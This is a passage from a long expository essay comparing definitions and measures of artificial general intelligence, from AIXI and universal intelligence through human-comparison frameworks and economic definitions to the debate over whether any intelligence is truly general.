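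The agent that maximizes universal intelligence is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. At every step, it considers all computable environments that fit its history, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build it, because no program can compute the weights. Even with the weights, the calculation would take too long to be practical. Programs can approximate AIXI, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that with brute-force methods, steady gains in intelligence require very rapidly growing amounts of computing.

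A definition that ignores computation therefore has a perfect solution that can be stated in one sentence, but this solution leaves out most of the difficulty of building an intelligent machine. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) make this objection in *Measuring universal intelligence* and add that exhaustive search might then count as an adequate method. Legg and Hutter reply that efficiency matters to engineers but isn't part of the meaning of "intelligent". If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain wouldn't lead us to call it more intelligent than the human.

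### Simple in which language?

Description lengths depend on the programming language, or *reference machine*, and so do the weights. Suppose the language in the example had a one-bit command for the hard puzzle, while the button games still took 3 bits each. The puzzle's weight would rise from 1/1,024 to 1/2, and the specialist would outscore the other agent 0.625 to 0.238, although neither agent had changed.

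Legg and Hutter knew that changing the language could alter rankings, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple languages. Leike and Hutter later proved that the effect can be as large as possible. When the task is only to predict a sequence, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors, but they show that no such guarantee exists for an agent that has to act.

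Their argument starts with any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. In a suitably chosen language, this environment's description is so short that the environment gets more weight than all the others combined. An AIXI that uses this language will follow the policy as long as it expects even a small reward for doing so, because the risk of losing all future reward outweighs any likely gain. Since it never departs from the policy, it never learns whether doing so would actually end its rewards.

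If the policy is bad enough, this AIXI will score close to the lowest possible under an ordinary language. Conversely, any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the highest possible under some language. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

They also call their languages unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness that could be used to exclude them. One proposed test requires that short programs can translate between the chosen language and an ordinary one. This would exclude some bad languages, but the translator in one direction can be very short. If AIXI obeys whenever it expects a reward above 0.001, the bad language needs at most ten extra bits to run the ordinary language's programs. The test also requires deciding which language is the ordinary one.

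Another remedy is to make AIXI explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its plausibility, and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent would eventually test both empty and real threats, and testing a real one could be ruinous in an environment with traps. Exploration also changes only the agent, so the weights in the score still depend on the language.

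Legg and Hutter also suggested letting agents practise on sample environments before the test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) say that AIXI would then do well whatever the language, but accept that the choice still matters for more limited agents, which includes every agent anyone can build. The proof shows that mathematics alone doesn't determine which language to use, not that all languages are equally sensible. People therefore have to decide which environments count as simple, which amounts to deciding which problems matter most.

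### The weight of simple environments

Some critics consider so wide a scope infeasible, while others complain that the weights make it too narrow in practice. Almost all environments have description lengths above 100 bits, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that these barely affect the score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so environments of up to 4 bits have about 95% of the weight. An agent that excelled in complex environments but was careless in simple ones would therefore score badly. Many of the simplest environments also give the same reward whatever the agent does, so they can't distinguish between agents.

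Some concentration of weight is unavoidable, because if infinitely many weights add up to a finite total, a finite number of environments must have nearly all of it. Weights that fall more slowly would reduce the concentration but not eliminate it. Bill Hibbard proposed counting only environments above a certain complexity, but it isn't clear where to set the minimum, and weak agents might score zero.

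Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that the choice between simple and complex environments matters less than it seems, because complex environments are full of simple patterns. For example, an environment might become one simple game if the agent's first move is left and another if it is right. Its description is about as long as both games' descriptions together, but the agent plays only one of the games.

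Short programs can also be harder to understand than their length suggests. Legg and Veness generated environments from random programs in a tiny programming language, discarding some that were obviously useless. Just under 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. Once programs reached 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed "quite incomprehensible" to them.

### Tests that people can run

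Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Chollet's score. Legg and Hutter compare this problem to testing for randomness. A sequence is random if it has no significant regularity of any kind, but nobody can check for every kind, so statisticians run a limited set of tests. If we defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore prefer to keep an ideal definition and improve the tests.

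One way to make a test computable is to count running time as part of complexity, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did for their letter series. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests using the Speed Prior, which gives more weight to environments that a computer can run quickly.

Legg and Veness's test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, generates programs by picking bits at random, which avoids having to calculate their complexity. Each additional bit halves the chance of getting a particular program, so short programs come up more often and the rewards can be averaged without weighting. The test discards programs that run for too long. It also runs each program twice, the second time with gains and losses swapped, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

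They tested six agents. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the random agent came last, and an agent that tracked the average reward for each action but ignored its observations came second to last. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard learning method, did better, and an approximation of AIXI did best. In shorter runs the AIXI approximation lost its lead because it learned slowly, so the ranking depended on the length of the run. Small changes to the programming language made little difference. This is encouraging, but all the variants came from one basic design, and Leike and Hutter's result concerns much larger changes.

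Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had proposed an *anytime intelligence test* a year earlier. They wanted it to work for people, animals and machines of any ability and speed. The test adapts its environments to the test-taker's level, and the examiner can stop it at any time, although a longer test gives a more accurate score.

To make this possible, they changed the definition. An environment's complexity is the length of its program plus the logarithm of its longest response time over a limited number of rounds. The agent's actions must always be able to affect its later rewards. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and random actions must earn zero on average, so a positive score means doing better than chance. They averaged the rewards instead of adding them up because they thought that, with a limited total, most of the reward would usually arrive early and encourage agents to be hasty.

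The rule about actions excludes environments that give zero reward forever after one wrong move, like the one in Leike and Hutter's proof, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a right first move leads to rewards between 0.99 and 1 from then on, and a wrong one to rewards between −1 and −0.99. The agent's later actions still have some effect and random play averages zero, so this environment is allowed unless the test also requires actions to have a minimum effect, an option Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention. In a language where this environment's program was very short, the first move could decide most of the score.

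In a related experiment by a group that included Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, people did no better than a simple Q-learning program in artificial environments with three, six or nine states. Legg and Veness suspect this was because the environments had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms better than people. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether humans would score much higher than some learning programs, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

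Legg and Veness consider a reference machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, which would give more weight to environments that resemble the real world. This machine would be much harder to build than their tiny language. People would probably do better on a test that used it, because evolution and experience have prepared them for such environments.

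## AGI as matching people or doing their paid work

Many definitions of AGI compare machines with people, either on mental tests or in paid work, because humans are the one example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts. For the same reason, most readers will blame the test when they learn that people did no better than a simple learning program in one of the experiments with artificial environments.

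### Why people make a good yardstick

Measuring universal intelligence requires choosing a programming language, and Chollet's formula requires description lengths that nobody can compute. Comparing a machine with people avoids both problems. Examiners give them the same tasks and see which does better.

The human level is also a threshold that people outside the field can recognise. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), grants that breadth and skill are matters of degree, so any line is partly arbitrary, but he thinks the human level is the natural place to draw it because the consequences change there. An AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes workers more productive, while one that could do almost everything people do would be more like an addition to the workforce. Employers and governments need to know when that point is near, and they could not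 learn that from a score in bits.

Courts may also need a threshold for AGI. Fletcher and Khan note that Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI included the claim that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. In September 2026, OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or might be imminent, with its model GPT-6 Astra.

Goertzel told George Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that "the human level is an arbitrary point." Some critics go further and say that humans are specialists themselves. Human ability also depends on tools, since a mathematician can do far more with good software than with a pencil. Anyone who measures AGI against human ability therefore has to specify which people, tasks and tools they mean.

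### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

The most detailed definition of this kind is in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, which says an AGI can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of statistical work on mental tests. The theory has three layers, with Spearman's *g* at the top, broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six, including smell, touch and bodily movement.

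Each ability they kept is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typing errors in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve competition algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | find the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
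| Working memory | add to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | spot what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

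A system earns points by passing thresholds. In arithmetic, for example, it gets one point for calculations such as 2,405 times 61 and another for simple word problems. Evaluators can use existing benchmarks as evidence, but must also check that the system has not memorised the answers. Different evaluators may reach somewhat different totals.

Full marks are harder to get than the phrase "a well-educated adult" suggests. On a reasoning test that uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of pattern puzzles, a system must reach the 90th percentile of people to get full marks, so about nine in ten people in the comparison group would lose points on that test alone. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested areas, which is a higher standard than having a degree.

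The equal weights are deliberate. Among people, reasoning tests predict performance on other mental tests well, which would be a reason to give them more weight, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't assume that the same holds for machines. This is sensible, but it weakens the case for borrowing human tests. A short test can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities tend to be correlated, whereas GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage.

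A test designed for people may also measure something different in a machine. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven-style puzzles when the puzzles were in words instead of pictures. Poor perception probably caused much of what looked like weak reasoning.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its score is now dated. A year later, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the two models' original scores in November 2026. Todd doubted that GPT-5.4 would reach 100% on every ability, even with software that let it work as an agent, but he did not score it. Khoja, who helped write the definition, gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.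 He later added a note to his essay with Hiscott, saying that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

### What the memory and learning items add

The storage items come closest to testing lasting learning. In one, an evaluator teaches the system an arbitrary cipher and names the cipher. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the evaluator asks the system to encrypt a message with it. In another, the system learns a procedure for cleaning up a type of dataset and has to apply it a week later. Evaluators run these tests in a new session, with internet search and other external tools turned off. Passing would be some evidence of what the Shanghai team called persistent capability expansion.

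A separate item, called adaptation, tests learning from feedback. It uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule and is told only "right" or "wrong" after each one. The rule later changes without warning, and the test-taker has to find the new one. A system passes if it makes fewer than 15 errors. GPT-5 did not pass.

Storage is worth 10 points and adaptation is worth 1, so a system that failed both could still score 89%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for storage would suffer from a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

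*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the ten scores because strong scores can hide a severe weakness. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, would expose the weakness but is too sensitive near zero. A zero on any ability makes the overall score zero, so GPT-5 would drop from 57% to 0%. A system with full marks on the nine abilities other than storage would score 0% with no points for storage and 79% with one point.

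Neither kind of average would measure transfer. A system that takes just as long to learn its tenth cipher as its first would get the same score as one that has learned how ciphers work.

### Levels of AGI

A single total also mixes how much a system can do with how well it does it. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else, while the first large language models could discuss almost anything, but often badly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because of their breadth. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reply that a system that can write code but often gets it wrong is not yet good enough. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, rates performance and breadth separately. The examples below are theirs.

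| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | at least equal to an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker | none |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none |
| Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | none |

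Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" best matches most earlier ideas of AGI. To qualify, a system must, on most cognitive tasks, reach the 50th percentile among adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, those are adults who are literate and fluent in English. Nobody is a typical tax adviser, Finnish translator and chemist all at once, so a Competent AGI would have a wider range than any individual. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this by comparing a system with one proficient person, not with the combined knowledge of all educated people.

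Under the DeepMind framework, a system counts as an AGI if it can do the tasks in a test, even if nobody uses it. If the definition required real-world use, a law against AI doctors could delay AGI without changing what any system can do. The system must be able to learn new skills, because developers can't prepare it for every possible use. Physical skills make a system more general but are not required.

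Morris and colleagues call for a "living benchmark" to which examiners keep adding tasks, but they do not provide a test themselves. They expect the pass mark to be very high but below 100%, because people are inconsistent too.

The framework has only two categories of breadth. Deep Blue and AlphaZero both count as narrow, even though AlphaZero, a later system, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats generality as a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes that scale as having five levels, based on how wide a range of tasks a system has mastered. The scale could therefore place AlphaZero above Deep Blue, but a system that could quickly learn many more tasks would move up only after learning them.

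Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also separate generality from social impact. They note that a technology transforms a society only if it keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to other inventions.

### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by another DeepMind team, proposed testing ten mental faculties, including learning, memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. Examiners would give the same tasks, instructions and tools to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show what share of the sample the system beats on each faculty, so an inability to learn would be obvious.

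Existing benchmarks cannot yet test everything the proposal covers. The DeepMind team says they have large gaps in learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking).

A system that beats the median on all ten faculties does at least as well as half the sample on each, but that half can include different people for each faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities do tend to go together, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten, so most adults would fail this test of human-level ability.

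The team wants to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and users get the whole product. It accepts that a model's measured intelligence will depend on its *harness*, the software around it that feeds it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. For example, a system that can search the internet may pass a test of memory for historical facts by looking them up.

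Hendrycks and colleagues turn off external tools when they test memory storage. They regard searching, or keeping everything in a very long conversation, as a workaround that hides a missing ability. The same product could therefore be rated as having excellent memory if tools are allowed and none if they are turned off.

### Doing people's paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI without reference to mental tests, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Employers already decide what work is worth and whether someone has done it well, and real jobs include awkward customers and unclear instructions, which tests usually leave out. A job also tests learning if it lasts long enough, because a new employee must learn the firm's procedures and correct her mistakes.

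Whether an AI can do "most" work depends on how work is counted. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, weights jobs by pay. In his *Economic Turing Test*, which Fletcher and Khan describe, an AI passes for a given job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would call AI "transformative", a term he prefers to AGI, once it could pass the test for jobs that make up half of all pay. In a town with 70 jobs that pay $30,000 and 30 that pay $150,000, an AI that could do only the well-paid jobs would cover 30% of the jobs but 68% of the pay.

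The price of work also changes when machines take it over. People once earned a living by doing calculations by hand, but hardly anyone would pay for this now. If AI makes a kind of work very cheap, that work becomes a smaller part of what is economically valuable, and the work AI can't do becomes a larger part. An AI could therefore keep improving and never do "most" economically valuable work, unless the definition uses the jobs and wages of a set date.

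Morris and colleagues object that economic value may not capture parts of intelligence such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. They also think OpenAI's definition implies that someone has to put a system to work before it counts as AGI, since it produces no value until then. It is unclear whether the definition includes physical work, but Morris and colleagues take OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that it does not.

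Profit is an even worse measure. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has made billions without being generally intelligent. Fletcher and Khan cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. The threshold mattered for their contract because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. Fletcher and Khan worry that such a clause gives companies a reason to delay announcing AGI or to keep its meaning vague.

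### Minimal AGI and the 1911 test

Legg and his DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis now define AGI by very different levels of human ability. Legg's "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. Ordinary people regularly learn to use a new phone or play a new card game, so a minimal AGI has to be able to learn such things too. His "full AGI" would cover the whole range of human thought, including its rarest achievements.

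Hassabis requires AGI to match the full range of human abilities, and has proposed a test for the top of that range. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The necessary ideas and observations were available by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity and argued that gravity bends light, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved space, and astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. The system could also check each new theory against Mercury's orbit.

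Passing the test would be impressive because, if the dates were right and the testers gave no hints, nobody could have put the answer in the training data. But it would be evidence of ability in physics only, and the system might still be unable to do everyday tasks such as planning a holiday. Failing would be weaker evidence, since almost every human would fail too. A system might also fail for lack of data, because there is far less text from before 1911 than modern models train on.

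### Archive and Apprentice

All these measures mix present skill with the ability to acquire more. Two hypothetical systems, Archive and Apprentice, show the difference. Suppose examiners list 1,000 mental tasks from working life, none of which is a test of learning. Archive does all of them as well as a typical skilled adult, but it can't learn. When the tax office introduces a new form, Archive fills it in wrongly, and still does so after a hundred corrections. Apprentice can do only 100 of the tasks, but with a week of practice and feedback it can learn any other mental task to the same standard without being rebuilt.

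| Definition | Archive | Apprentice on its first day |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback and transfer | far from AGI | close to AGI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 89% at best | 11%, plus points for the skills it has |
| Competent AGI | depends on whether learning is compulsory | no |
| OpenAI's charter | possibly, until the work changes | no |
| Minimal AGI | no | no |

The usual reply to the Archive case is that 1,000 tasks are too few, and that no system could pass a long enough list without learning. This is why Morris and colleagues want examiners to keep adding tasks. Suppose they add 50 a year and Archive can do none of them. Its score falls to 95% after one year and 67% after ten. Archive would eventually fail, but with a pass mark of 90% it would still count as an AGI for two years. If its developers retrained it on the new tasks every year, it would never fail, but the developers would be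 doing the adapting, as Deep Blue's team did between matches.

Examiners could instead add tests of learning to the list. One such test among 1,000 tasks would hardly affect the score, so passing it would have to be compulsory. Morris and colleagues call learning a prerequisite for generality, but leave open whether a system must always pass particular tasks, such as those that test metacognition. If passing the learning test is compulsory, Archive is not an AGI under either their definition or the one based on feedback and transfer.

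They still disagree about Apprentice. Morris and colleagues use "potential" to mean tasks a system can already do but that nobody has given it outside a test, not tasks it could learn. This is reasonable because Apprentice would need 900 weeks, or more than 17 years, to learn the rest of the list one task at a time. Someone who needs an accountant tomorrow should choose Archive. But software is easy to copy, and 100 copies of Apprentice would finish the list in nine weeks if each could learn different tasks and share the results.

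This difference rarely shows in people because their skill is evidence that they can learn, as with Chollet's chess player. A well-educated adult also doesn't need someone to assign her every task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether it is enough for a machine to perform well when prompted. Archive might do every task on the list perfectly and never start one by itself.

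Archive could put people out of work if their jobs consist of tasks it can already do, even though it doesn't learn. A government worried about unemployment would therefore have good reason to track systems' present skills, even if it agreed that Archive was not an AGI. It would also need to track how fast systems learn, or it might have only nine weeks' warning of what Apprentice could do.

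## The case that no intelligence is general

Definitions that compare machines with people assume that people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, rejected this assumption on a podcast in December 2025. He said that people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion," according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. The psychologist Steven Pinker had also called the concept of general intelligence meaningless, though he did not mean the *g* factor.

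Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, make the full argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They say evolution made people good at a narrow set of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people mistake this set for the full range of possible tasks because they cannot see their own blind spots.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. Computers play far better than he does, and it is no longer hard to write a program that beats him. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it. LeCun attributes this to brains lacking the speed and memory to search through enough lines of play.

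They consider two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can plan, reason, see and move in ways that serve many purposes. They reply that such an adult couldn't compose a symphony like Beethoven's. The second is that people can specialize in anything, from plumbing to medicine. They think this is closer to the truth, but they also think people adapt well only to the kinds of tasks evolution prepared them for.

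The chess example is weaker evidence against general intelligence than it seems. Carlsen's losses to computers show a limit on how well people can learn one game, but generality depends on how many kinds of problem they can learn to solve. Our distant ancestors didn't play chess, yet a child who doesn't know the rules can grow up to beat almost everyone alive. Tasks that people can't learn at all are better evidence. For example, no amount of practice will let a swimmer sense electrical fields in the water, as some fish do.

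### Two axes and three criteria

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether the AI must be able to *do* tasks from the start or *learn* them. The second is scope: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Neither axis covers the resources or human help a system may use.

They also require a definition to meet three criteria. It must be *feasible*, meaning that a system could satisfy it in theory; *consistent*, meaning that anything it calls general really is general; and *assessable*, meaning that it provides a clear measure of progress that suggests what to work on next. In their view, all the main definitions fail.

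| Definition | Criterion it fails | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | consistent | human cognition isn't general |
| Chollet | consistent | he calls human intelligence "general" only in a limited sense |
| Morris and colleagues | feasible | finite resources can't produce such broad, high performance |
| Legg and Hutter | feasible | the scope is every computable environment |
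| OpenAI's charter | consistent, assessable | it covers only paid work, and the list of tasks keeps growing |

The objection about consistency depends on the word "general" and would disappear if Hendrycks and colleagues had called their target "human-level AI". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the name of a field's goal matters, because the belief that humans are general has led researchers to pursue the overly narrow goal of copying them.

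The judgments that some definitions fail on feasibility are harder to accept. Universal intelligence is a scale with no pass mark, so every agent already has a score on it. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each, but Morris and colleagues require competence in most human cognitive tasks, which is a long but finite list. The argument also doesn't apply to a learner that spends energy only on the tasks it encounters and reuses what it learns.

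### What the No Free Lunch theorems prove

The mathematical part of the critics' case comes from the *No Free Lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s. In Goldfeder and colleagues' summary, no single algorithm works best for every problem. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert explains that the result assumes every possible problem has the same weight, in which case all algorithms perform equally well on average.

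Suppose two forecasters have seen three sunny days and must predict the next two. Repeater always predicts more of the same, and Contrarian always predicts a change from those three days. The table shows how many days each gets right.

| Next two days | Repeater | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| sun, sun | 2 | 0 |
| sun, rain | 1 | 1 |
| rain, sun | 1 | 1 |
| rain, rain | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** |

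Any other method would also average 1, even if it used the three days of past weather, because each day is sunny in exactly half of the cases.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a larger example. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range, and it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. About 288 quintillion rules fit these three observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. Most people would guess that the rule also leaves 0 unchanged, but if all the rules are equally likely, 0 is no better a guess than 9.

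Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same counting to a series of problems and find that, if every series is equally likely, solving the first thousand gives no information about the next. Transfer would therefore be impossible. This is a problem for the critics, who want to replace generality with adaptability, because no system would adapt better than any other if all problems were equally likely.

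### A world with patterns

The tie between the forecasters disappears if some kinds of weather are more likely than others. Suppose the chance of two more sunny days is 50%, the chance of each mixed outcome is 20%, and the chance of two rainy days is 10%. Repeater then gets an average of 1.4 days right and Contrarian 0.6.

Wolpert says that equal weighting is a tool for proving theorems and shouldn't be read as a claim about the world. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe when all search algorithms tie on average. All the problems in a set must be equally likely, and scrambling any problem's values must produce another problem in the set. If the task were to find the highest point on a map, a set that included a map of the Alps would also have to include every map made by rearranging the same heights. Igel and Toussaint conclude that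 the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form such a set. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that intelligence is useful only in worlds with some regularities, so a definition needn't require it to work on every possible problem.

But Wolpert warns that unequal weights don't by themselves favor any particular method. In a place where rain usually follows three sunny days, Contrarian would win. Anyone who believes in general learners therefore has to show that real problems share patterns and that one learner can use those patterns in many domains.

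In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found that real data sets have much shorter descriptions than random ones. They also took neural networks designed for images and trained them on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, rearranged to look like pictures. The networks still learned patterns that held for new data. Even untrained language models assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences. These results show that a learner built for one domain can beat chance in very different ones, but not that it can match a specialist there.

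Evolution also needed an initial bias toward simple rules. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that each follow a fixed rule for turning one number into another. The creatures are tested once a day and die if they get a number wrong. If every possible rule is equally common at first, those that survive the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. In nature, they argue, simple rules would have been more common from the start because simple molecular circuits form more easily. On this account, people are specialists in worlds with simple patterns, but that specialty covers a great many problems.

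The critics are right that generality always depends on the choice of problems. Majumdar (2026) proves in *The Relativity of AGI* that no definition of AGI can be independent of which tasks count and how often they come up. He concludes that claims of AGI that don't specify both are undefined rather than false. Definitions that state their scope, such as the Shanghai team's, already meet this objection.

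### General or universal?

Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the problems it learns from, The Decoder reports. But he called brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines (idealised computers that can run any program) and said they could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk added only "Demis is right", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

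Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Theirs is the stronger argument, because a system that can run any program may still be unable to find the right one. A laptop, for example, is also an approximate Turing machine, but it learns nothing until someone installs a program that learns.

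Hassabis's other argument is more convincing. People invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, and he thinks this matters more than how imperfectly they play chess. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare people with falcons and whales in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface. Each would die in the other's habitat, but people have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in machines they designed.

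Aircraft and submarines are the achievements of many people over centuries, so they make one brain look more capable than it is. Still, a child born almost anywhere could learn to fly an aircraft or help design a submarine, and no falcon could learn to do either.

*Response to Blake Richards* answers a neuroscientist who shares LeCun's doubts by separating two everyday meanings of "general". "In general, Boston has nice weather" allows for some rain, while a general proof in mathematics allows no exceptions. The post uses the first sense for AGI. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025) similarly defines generality as the capacity to acquire competence in new domains, and argues that LeCun's denial holds only if "general" means competence at all possible problems.

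Yudkowsky uses a *hash function* to show why universality is the wrong standard. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and if the function is secure, there is no practical way to recover the text from the code. Suppose someone hashes a long random text and writes a tiny program that stores the text and prints it on request. The program can output the text that produced the code, but a vastly more intelligent system could not, unless it inspected the program or got it to print the text. So no mind that fits in the physical universe can solve every problem. Human learning is still broader than a bee's, since a person can study a beehive and a beaver's dam, then design a dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

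No Free Lunch, limited memory and the hash function all count against universality, but they don't show that all systems are equally general. People's inability to sense electrical fields does count against human generality, because it limits what they can learn, but it doesn't show that human generality is absent. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* defends the opposite extreme, that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. Such gaps in human learning are a bigger problem for that view.

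### Do specialists win?

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will outperform generalists. Their example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein shapes because its developers designed and trained it for that one task. They doubt that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry could match a specialist at either. Training on several tasks can cause negative transfer, where learning one task worsens performance on another. Some large models avoid this by sending each input to a specialized part of the network.

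However, a system with specialized parts is still one system, and most definitions of AGI don't say how it must work inside. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that a generalist might match a specialist by developing specialized parts of its own.

The history of game-playing programs also complicates their case. Deep Blue's methods never mastered Go, but the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement points out that a variant of the first algorithm to master Go later broke records in chess and played Atari video games well. A more general method therefore outperformed programs specialized for chess. It had to train separately for each game, though, so in effect it produced a different specialist each time.

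*Response to Blake Richards* takes this idea further, arguing that a general AI asked to fold proteins would download AlphaFold or, if AlphaFold didn't exist, read the research and try to invent it. The post imagines giving the mathematician John von Neumann the relevant scientific literature, a cluster of computers and 30 years to invent AlphaFold himself. It then imagines giving him a robotics laboratory and asking him to build a robot traffic guard. Working out how to build the two systems is similar in many ways, even though folding proteins and directing traffic have almost nothing in common. The post says only that von Neumann might succeed. But if such an AI is possible, the fact that specialized systems are better at each task is not an argument against a general system that builds them.

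### Minds that don't fit on one line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept that some minds are more general than others, but reject the common picture of a single line from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are very many of both and no neutral way to weight them, so two equally reasonable models might give very different scores for the same system's intelligence.

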